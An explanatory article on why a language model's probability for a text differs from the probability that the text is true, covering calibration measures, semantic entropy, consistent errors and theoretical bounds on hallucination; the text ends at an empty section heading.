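# When the likelihood of a text and the likelihood that it is true come apart

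## What does a language model's probability measure?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to build a reply one word at a time, adding each word to the text and then computing the probabilities again. Each probability is an estimate of how likely a word is to come next, which is different from how likely the answer is to be true. A high probability for "Canberra" as the capital of Australia may still be a reason to trust that answer.

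A language model's probability measures how likely a piece of text is to appear, not how likely it is to be true. The two can differ, so a model can assign a high probability to a false answer. People who have no other way to check what the model wrote are the most exposed to such errors.

### From tokens to whole texts

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". Its illustrative model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce such probabilities, the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. To generate text, the program usually draws a token at random according to the probabilities,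 appends it to the text, and repeats.

The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

p(t₁ t₂ … tₙ | context) = p(t₁ | context) × p(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | context, t₁ … tₙ₋₁) × p(end | context, t₁ … tₙ)

In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the text continues with "all the" with probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. That figure covers every text that begins this way. Multiplying by the formula's last factor, the probability that the text stops there, gives the *string probability*, which is the probability of one exact, complete sequence of words in a given context. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) sets out this form of the rule, with a special end-of-sequence symbol.

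The probability of a string shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. Keeling and Street (2024) calculate in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. Researchers therefore often use a per-token figure instead, such as the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.8 in this example) or its inverse, the perplexity (1.25). A text has low perplexity when the model assigns high probabilities to its tokens.

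### What the training objective rewards

A base model is a model that has had only one kind of training, in predicting the next token of existing text. At each position in the training text the program computes its probabilities, looks up which token really came next, and incurs a penalty:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

In the example above, the loss is 0.82 if "all" came next and 2.53 if "that" did (using natural logarithms). Jurafsky and Martin derive this loss from the general formula for cross-entropy, which measures the distance between a predicted distribution and the correct one. In language modelling, the correct distribution assigns probability 1 to the token that occurred and 0 to all others, leaving only the term for that token. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over billions or trillions of tokens.

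This average is lowest when the model's probability for each next word matches how often that word follows the same context in the training text. Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur a hundred times in the training text, in contexts that are otherwise alike, and that "Canberra" follows sixty times and "Sydney" forty. A model that gives "Canberra" probability q and "Sydney" probability 1 − q has an average loss of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. If the counts were swapped, the best value would be 0.4. The calculation depends on the counts, not on which city is the capital. Keeling and Street accordingly describe the end point of training as a set of estimates close to the distribution of tokens in the training data.

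An older textbook example makes the same point with less at stake. A language model should give "dog bites man" a higher probability than "man bites dog", according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), because the phrase is much more frequent. This is good prediction, and it settles nothing about who bit whom on a particular afternoon. (Linguists draw a similar line between the probability of a sentence and its grammaticality, which Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) treat as distinct notions in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*.)

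The training objective rewards predicting what people will write, so truth matters only as far as it helps with that prediction. It often helps, because people write a great deal that is true. For example, a model that could not work out square roots would do badly at continuing "The square root of 4 is".

Truth also helps prediction in a less obvious way. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that false statements tend to appear together. They used news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the event mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as independence would predict. A program can therefore use signs of unreliability early in a text to predict what comes later. For example, a claim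 that the Earth is flat becomes more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether training exploits this by training very small networks on four-token sequences made up of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. The networks first memorised the correct pairs. Their internal activations came to separate the true sequences from the false ones much more slowly, and this separation lowered the loss. So a network can acquire something like a marker of truth from training on prediction alone. However, "true" here means the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data, so the experiment cannot distinguish truth from the majority view, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge.

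*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether a model favors correct solutions when correct and wrong ones are equally frequent in its training text. The text consisted of mathematical problems, each appearing twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the summed probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) gave it 59.0%, though smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at the four sizes tested. Krestnikov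 attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

These are toy models, and one false rule was an exception. It corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, and it lost ground to the correct answer for reasons Krestnikov cannot yet explain. Still, runs with up to 3.08 billion parameters point the same way. When the choice of wrong answer followed a pattern the model could learn, the correct share fell from 55% to 43%. Training to predict text tends to work against scattered mistakes because they are hard to predict, but a consistent mistake can be as easy to predict as the truth.

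All of this concerns base models. The assistants that people use have also gone through *post-training*, which means every later stage of training. Jurafsky and Martin list instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests with suitable responses; preference alignment, which trains it towards responses that people or other models preferred; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A post-trained model still outputs a probability for each next token, but because it has been trained towards particular responses, that probability is no longer simply an estimate of what people write. It may match how accurate the model is better or worse than before.

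### Four quantities called "confidence"

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three replies have any probability: "Canberra" with 0.40, "It's Canberra" with 0.15, and "Sydney" with 0.45.

"Sydney" is the most likely string, so a program that always output the most likely string would give a false answer here. The other two strings both give the correct answer, and their probabilities add up to 0.55. This sum is the *answer probability*, the total probability of all the strings that express one answer. The most likely answer is therefore true even though the most likely string is false, and a reply sampled from the model has a 0.55 chance of being correct.

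Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the general form. Let B be a function that assigns each reply z to an answer. For a question x,

answer probability of k = sum of p(z | x) over all replies z with B(z) = k

Nobody can list all the ways to write "Canberra", so in practice researchers estimate the answer's probability by sampling. Nakkiran and colleagues draw many replies to the same question, use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears. Keeling and Street illustrate the method with a film question. If 95 out of 100 replies name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the estimate is 95%. A related measure, semantic entropy, describes how spread out the answers are. To compute it, one groups replies that imply each other, adds up the probability in each group, and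 takes the entropy over the groups (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). In the Canberra case the entropy is 0.688, against a maximum of 0.693 for two answers, so the model's probability is split almost evenly between them.

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina et al., 2024) treats string probability as a weak baseline because it reflects confidence in a claim's wording as well as in the claim itself. A real answer can be worded in many ways, and a string's probability covers only one of them.

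A further approach is to put the proposed answer back in front of the model and ask whether it is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, under the name *P(True)*. The prompt contains the question and one proposed answer, and requests "True" or "False". The score is the probability of the token "True":

P(True) = p("True" | question, proposed answer, request for a verdict)

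One can also sample the verdict many times and count how often "True" comes up. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes both this variant and the direct one. P(True) is itself a next-token probability, but it is the probability of a verdict on the answer, so it need not equal the probability of the answer. The invented model could give "Canberra" a P(True) of 0.9 and "Sydney" a P(True) of 0.7, although the two cannot both be right. Kadavath and colleagues had good results with base models in 2022, at least when the prompt included a few worked examples. However, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports many models whose P(True) is close to 1 whether or not the answer is correct.

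Finally, one can ask the model how sure it is and use the figure it writes, called its *stated confidence*. The "80%" in such a reply is itself generated text, so this method is less direct than it looks. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that a language model outputs a sequence of tokens that represents a number, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs the number itself. A model could produce plausible percentages by imitating how people write them.

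In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much these percentages depend on the answer being judged. They gave five models either the reference answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question, and had each model write only the probability. On average, the models gave the correct answer a probability 0.056 higher than the wrong one. In 46% of the pairs they gave both answers the same probability, and in 22% they gave the wrong answer a higher one.

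It is unclear whether any of these numbers show what a model believes. Keeling and Street argue that language models plausibly have degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual techniques may fail to measure such beliefs even if they exist. Someone deciding which answers to trust doesn't need to settle this question. They only need the number to go up and down with correctness, which they can test.

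### Scoring a confidence measure

Any such test needs a definition of correctness. Mahaut and colleagues define a fact as information that accurately represents a state of the world, and a truthful statement as one whose meaning reports such a state. Here, "true" likewise means agreeing with the facts, and applies only to claims that have a settled answer, not to matters of taste or open controversies. The claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia is true however many people write otherwise. Benchmarks only approximate truth in this sense, because they compare a model's answer with a reference answer, and the score depends on the rule for comparing them. When Kim and Kang switched from a lenient matching rule to an exact one, measured accuracy fell by 0.106 on average, with the answers unchanged.

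If we know which answers are right, we can judge a confidence score in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. If the score is perfectly calibrated, 70% of answers with confidence 0.7 are right. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 70 of these are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 are right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

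ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The gaps here are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10, where 0 would be perfect. The choice of bins is a convention. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The answers at 0.9 contribute 70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 = 25 and those at 0.6 contribute 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 24, so the score over all 200 answers is 49/200 = 0.245. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest probabilities minimise the expected score. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² is smallest when the confidence c equals p.

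The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which form 9,100 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 70 × 40 = 2,800 of them, and 4,500 pairs tie. So AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250)/9,100, or about 0.555, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

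Now keep the 200 answers as they are and change only the scores:

| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first hundred, 0.6 for the second | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 for the first hundred, 0.6 for the second | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 0.15 for every right answer, 0.05 for every wrong one | 0.57 | 0.471 | 1 |

Overall, 65% of the answers are right. A model that assigns 0.65 to every answer is perfectly calibrated and improves on the original Brier score, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check. The numbers in the last row are badly calibrated, but someone who accepted the answers above 0.1 and rejected the rest would make no mistakes.

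Kim and Kang measured something close to this split. They kept the answers of five models on four question sets fixed and computed each answer's per-token probability twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced it. With the original prompt, the average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because scores that had mostly been too low were now too high by a similar amount. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it ranked the answers better than the token probabilities computed after the bare question, but worse than those computed after the original prompt. Which signal is more informative can therefore depend on the text before the answer.

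## When do a pretrained model's probabilities match how often it is right?

Prompt wording also mattered in an influential test of base models. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labeled each option with a letter, asked for the letter of the answer, and read off the probability of each letter. The largest model was well calibrated in this format, even on deliberately difficult or misleading question sets. Calibration generally improved with model size, and also improved when the prompt included a few solved questions.

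Answering with a letter avoids the problem of wording, because a single token such as "B" can stand for the answer however one phrases it. The models were less well calibrated when they had to write out the whole option.

A list of options also makes the task easier because the model only has to compare a few candidates. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The model did better when they showed it one candidate answer and asked whether the answer was true. The probability it gave to "true", called P(True), matched how often the answers were true except near 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident.

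Those candidates came from the question sets. The models found their own answers harder to judge, probably because a model rarely samples an answer that it gives a low probability. Without solved examples, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Twenty solved examples made it reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for computer programs and worked solutions than for short answers.

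Self-evaluation carried over badly to some new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They called this score P(IK), for "I know", and took the training labels from 30 sampled answers per question. After training only on trivia questions from TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on school maths problems and 0.606 on filling in a missing word, where its P(IK) scores were far too low throughout. Adding the missing-word task, arithmetic and programming to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.752 on school maths and 0.853 on the missing-word task.

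Much of P(IK) may also reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. P(IK) was only five to seven percentage points higher for the model that could answer than for the other.

### Counting answers by meaning

Most questions don't come with lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested whether base models are also calibrated when they answer in their own words. They sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and grouped the replies by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer matched the reference.

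They ran more than 650 such evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets were mathematical. GSM8K has school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 is mostly at competition level. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, were factual. SimpleQA's makers selected its questions to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each prompt contained five solved examples and specified one of three answer styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (in maths only) a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

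Base models were well calibrated in nearly all the evaluations, with little difference between brief answers and full sentences, so their calibration does not depend on a particular wording. Models with less than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as models a hundred times larger, because they make many more mistakes but their samples are correspondingly more scattered. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of multiple-choice answer letters.

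Chain of thought was an exception to this pattern, because it made base models more accurate on the maths sets but also underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, yet its share of the vote, which served as the confidence, was often only modestly ahead of the others. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the correct number and the rest make various mistakes, the confidence is 0.6, although the most common answer would nearly always be right.

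### Why predicting text could produce calibration

The training objective has no term for groups of answers or confidence in them. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by considering how a small correction could reduce a miscalibrated model's training loss.

Take all the questions on which a model's most common answer has a confidence of 0.7, and suppose that this answer is right only 60% of the time. Now multiply the probability of every string that expresses the answer by the same factor, e^τ, and rescale so that all probabilities again sum to 1. The average loss on the correct replies changes by

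change in loss = log(0.3 + 0.7e^τ) − 0.6τ

The logarithm comes from the rescaling, and the other term comes from the 60% of questions where the correct reply is among the adjusted strings. The sum is lowest when e^τ is about 0.64, which reduces the confidence from 0.7 to exactly 0.6 and the loss by 0.023. If the answer had been right 70% of the time, the best choice would have been τ = 0, which leaves the model unchanged.

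Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers exactly when no correction that depends only on its confidence can lower its loss, so a miscalibrated model can be improved by such a correction. The proof holds for any way of grouping replies, by meaning or otherwise. They also prove an approximate version, in which a nearly calibrated model has little to gain from such corrections.

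Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that a base model has already made every correction that is easy for it to learn, since training would otherwise have lowered the loss further. This is much weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible one. It also fits how developers work, because they track the loss on text outside the training set and stop training before it rises. (Developers of image classifiers often train past that point to improve accuracy, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.) An earlier theorem partly supports the assumption. Roughly, if small networks can express a correction, then the best network in a somewhat larger family would gain little from it. But the theorem does not show that training finds that best network.

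It remains to ask which corrections are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it cannot directly turn down "all replies that mean Canberra". It has to change the probability of each token t as it goes:

corrected p(t) ∝ p(t) × (1 − g + g·e^τ)

Here g is the probability that the reply will end up in the largest group if t comes next. The model therefore needs an estimate of g, even before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small circuit added to the network can make the correction. They do not prove that training will produce such a circuit, so this link, too, is partly conjecture.

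A model can plausibly predict from the question "What is the capital of Australia?" alone how often it will answer Canberra and how often Sydney. In a long maths problem, the final number depends on calculations the model has not yet written down. Chain of thought helps because it lets the model compute an answer it could not have given immediately, and for the same reason the model cannot predict the distribution of its answers in advance.

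If the argument is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but chain of thought or post-training can break that calibration. Post-training can do so because reinforcement learning and preference training don't minimise the prediction loss on which the proof relies. Many of the post-trained models were indeed overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the one trained only to imitate example replies was better calibrated than the one that had also gone through preference training, which supports this explanation.

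Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the supposed cause directly. They trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen base models to output the model's own final answer to a GSM8K problem, right or wrong, straight from the question. Where the add-on could closely reproduce the distribution of answers, the original model tended to be well calibrated, so one could predict calibration without knowing any correct answers. However, the test has only 15 data points, all from one model family and one question set. Most of the poorly calibrated points are the chain-of-thought runs, so some other effect of reasoning at length could produce much the same pattern.

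The theory has limited bearing on truth, because in the proof a reply is "right" if it matches one drawn from the same distribution as the training text. For trivia questions, such a reply is usually true, because people who write down the question and its answer mostly get it right. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the result to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their analysis does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say". Even so, their largest model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA when it could see the lettered options, so the format can matter even there.

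### Calibration after long reasoning

A large benchmark from 2026 is more favourable to chain of thought. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* covers 685,000 replies to science and maths questions, with average lengths ranging from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on graduate-level science. The researchers sampled ten replies to each prompt and used the share that agreed as the confidence. This share tracked accuracy well across models and question sets, although the models had gone through post-training and reasoned at length. The other three measures tested, including P(True) and stated confidence, did not.

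This suggests that there is a route to calibration that the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues misses. It does not refute the theory, which gives conditions under which calibration should appear and leaves open what happens otherwise. The two studies also measured different things. In the 2026 benchmark, a multiple-choice question with four options became four separate true-or-false judgements, so a model that rejected every option would be right on three of them. The researchers left base models out of this experiment because they understood the long-form task too poorly. Their summary statistic was the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even for a model that is consistently underconfident, as the base models were on maths. However, the calibration plots do show that confidence closely matched accuracy, and the arithmetic questions, which had free numerical answers,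 gave similar results. The vote share can therefore still match accuracy after long reasoning, but nobody has yet tested the same models under both designs.

### Semantic entropy

Repeated sampling can also serve to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. For this purpose the ranking of the answers matters more than the exact numbers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, scored each question x by the entropy over groups of replies that share a meaning:

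SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

Here P(c | x) is the total probability of group c. If the model's probabilities are not available, each group's share of the samples works about as well. A second language model judges whether two replies imply each other. Ten samples that all agree have a semantic entropy of 0, ten that split eight to two have 0.50, and ten with ten different meanings have 2.30.

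Farquhar and colleagues focused on errors they call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning a different random seed would have produced a different answer. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D instead.

Across 30 combinations of six models and five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and maths, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact token sequences, which also counts differences in phrasing, reached 0.691, P(True) reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.687. Semantic entropy's score was stable across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, staying between 0.78 and 0.81. All six were chat or instruction-tuned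 models, so disagreement between samples can be informative even where there is no theoretical reason to expect calibration.

The method can raise false alarms. One model gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the entropy rose because the grouping step treated these as different answers. Different answers can also all be correct. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that the entropy of sampled computer programs became a worse guide to success as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different programs that worked.

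### Errors that do not vary

If all the samples fall into one group, that group has probability 1 and the entropy is zero (since log 1 = 0), whether the answer is true or false. Drawing more samples does not help, because it only improves the estimate of the model's own distribution, and a model can put nearly all of its probability on a false answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method does not detect consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

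In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The authors sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likelier tokens and so makes agreement more common than at a temperature of 1.

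A nearly calibrated model can show the same trend. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Its samples all agree on 800 of them, and 16 of those answers are wrong. On the other 200, its top answer has a confidence of 0.6, and 80 are wrong. A better model's samples all agree on 950 questions, with 19 wrong answers, and its top answer has a confidence of 0.6 on the other 50, with 20 wrong. Both models' unanimous answers are right 98% of the time, close to the 100% that perfect calibration requires. But the share of errors that disagreement between samples cannot reveal rises from a sixth to almost half. Good calibration therefore limits how often unanimous answers are wrong without limiting the share of a model's errors that are unanimous.

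Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four models and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Most of this drop is inevitable, because self-consistent errors are defined as those whose samples agree. P(True) does not depend on agreement between samples, so its results are more informative. Its AUROC also fell, from between 0.67 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.75. A different model may be better at spotting these errors. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently got wrong.

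More recent models also have the problem, though its size is hard to estimate. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to most questions from models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Depending on the question set, all the samples fell into a single group for between 39% and 99% of the questions that the models got wrong. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven sets, little better than guessing.

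These figures probably overstate how often the models repeated themselves. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity, without checking whether each implied the other. Two answers that differ only in a year or a digit can look almost identical by that measure. On their set of financial summaries, the samples fell into a single group in 99% of the wrong cases, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 for GPT-5.4. A variant that uses the degree of similarity between the same samples, without grouping them, reached 0.750, so the samples must have differed in ways the grouping did not capture. The variant did little better than the original on most of the other sets, and the sets are small, with 30 to 200 questions each.

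A stricter count gives a much lower figure. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's false answers on one question set were identical in all ten samples. This count excludes errors that the model repeated in different words, so semantic entropy would probably miss a larger share.

Models that write and repair software also repeat their mistakes. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models worked on the same 50 coding tasks several times. GPT-5 consistently produced an invalid solution on 19 tasks, and Llama 4 did so on 33. At least three of the four models consistently failed on the same seven tasks, so even different models can agree on an error.

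## Why does a well-calibrated model still state falsehoods?

Calibration doesn't rule out errors, because a perfectly calibrated model is still wrong 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.6. Many errors remain after training on trillions of tokens, for several reasons. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones its training text omits. For other questions, the text contains the true answer but repeats a false one more often, and the model learns to reproduce those proportions. Even when true and false answers appear equally often, training favors the true ones little or not at all if the false ones follow a consistent rule.

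### Facts that follow no pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it. What a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary. A model can't work it out from a rule, so it can only guess unless it has read about that lunch. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model will make false statements about arbitrary facts at a predictable rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

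Suppose the training text consists of short documents that each state one fact, and we draw another document from the same source. To estimate the probability that it states a fact missing from the training text, we can remove one training document at random and check whether its fact appears in any of the others. The fact will be missing exactly when it appeared only once. The share of training documents whose fact appears only once, called the *singleton rate*, therefore estimates the probability that the next document will state a new fact. The idea comes from Alan Turing.

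Kalai and Vempala define calibration by comparison with the source of the text. Among statements to which the model gives probability z, the average probability in the source should also be z. If the singleton rate is 20%, about 20% of what the source produces next will be new, so a calibrated model has to give unseen statements about 20% of its probability. But nearly all unseen statements are false, and by assumption the training text gives no hint as to which are true. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

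rate of false statements ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

There is no much higher bound that holds in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose rate of false statements is no higher than the singleton rate. (It memorises the training facts and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over everything else, so nobody would want to use it.)

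### Producing a valid answer and recognising one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar bound by way of a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given output is valid. Half the test cases are valid outputs from the source, and half are errors picked at random from the E possible ones. Any language model can do this task if one accepts the outputs to which it gives a probability above 1/E and rejects the rest. With V possible valid outputs,

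rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the model and the source in the total probability they give to the accepted outputs.

For example, suppose the test wrongly accepts 10% of the possible errors and wrongly rejects valid outputs that make up 30% of the source. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates one of them more than 10% of the time. If δ is small, the model must also place about 30% of its probability on rejected outputs. The valid outputs among these have a probability of at most 1/E each, or V/E in total, so the rest of the 30% goes to errors. If V/E is also small, the model generates errors about 40% of the time or more, which is twice the misclassification rate of 20%.

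A small δ is a mild form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold. If δ were not zero, one could lower the training loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Training to predict text should therefore make δ small, for much the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues give for calibration in general.

Birthdays are the standard example. Adam Kalai, the lead author, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the right date is in autumn. (DeepSeek-V3 had gone through post-training, so this illustrates the problem and does not test the theorem.) Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the birthdays of other people are no help in finding it. For questions of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

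error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a base model with δ = 0 gives a wrong date at least 18.9% of the time. The 2023 formula is of little use here, because its third term alone would be 300/364, or 0.82.

A model that doesn't know a person's birthday and gives every date a probability of 1/365 is well calibrated. It states a falsehood only because it has to output a date. Repeated sampling would usually show that the model is guessing, because the dates would vary, as they did for Kalai's birthday.

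### What the proofs assume, and how abstaining escapes them

Both proofs assume that the training documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, and that everything in them is true. In the 2023 version, each document contains at most one fact and the model writes without a prompt. The 2025 version allows questions and "I don't know" replies, but each question has a single right answer, which is chosen at random and can be worded in only one way. Some of these simplifications make the model look more accurate than it would be in practice, since errors in the training text would probably lead to more false statements.

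The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is less generous to the model. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a model could make good guesses about the lunches of people who eat the same thing every day, and that real documents, which contain many facts, might allow fewer falsehoods than the bound requires. The assumption also leaves almost no room for a model to say something both new and true, as Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. But models can do this. In July 2026, for example, a mathematician working with Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

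Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each has a one-in-five chance of being true, a model that draws on the frontier will produce, on average, four false statements for every true one. They fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas or edits to DNA sequences, and varied the share of training examples that were one of a kind. Raising that share led to more correct answers on unseen problems in both fields. In the one setting where they also counted false proposals, those increased too. However, a formula counted as one of a kind only if no other example combined the same chemical elements, which is stricter than requiring the formula itself to appear only once.

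Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound more directly. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the previous one alone, on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then deliberately disturbed the calibration of small transformers by repeating some training examples. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning cut false statements by roughly 40%. Repetition at that stage made two GPT-2 models worse, but repetition at the start improved them by 8–10%. So miscalibration can reduce false statements, as the formula allows, but not reliably.

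The bound does not explain some familiar errors, such as invented references. Most books and articles are mentioned in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest that a model that does so may lack the capacity to store all the real ones.

The bound does not make falsehoods inevitable. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up a fixed list of answers and abstains on everything else. These models can avoid errors because they are badly calibrated to text. Documents rarely say that the writer doesn't know somebody's birthday, so a model that often abstains gives abstentions far more probability than they have in the source. That makes δ large, and the bound no longer requires any errors. Training to predict text discourages such frequent abstention.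 Post-training can produce it, although common grading schemes reward guessing over abstaining.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent falsehoods if the model still makes statements outside its training text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in the 2023 setting, any model that gives some probability to such statements almost certainly gives some to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. With at most a million facts among a trillion unseen statements, each unseen statement has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

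### Calibration to text and calibration to the world

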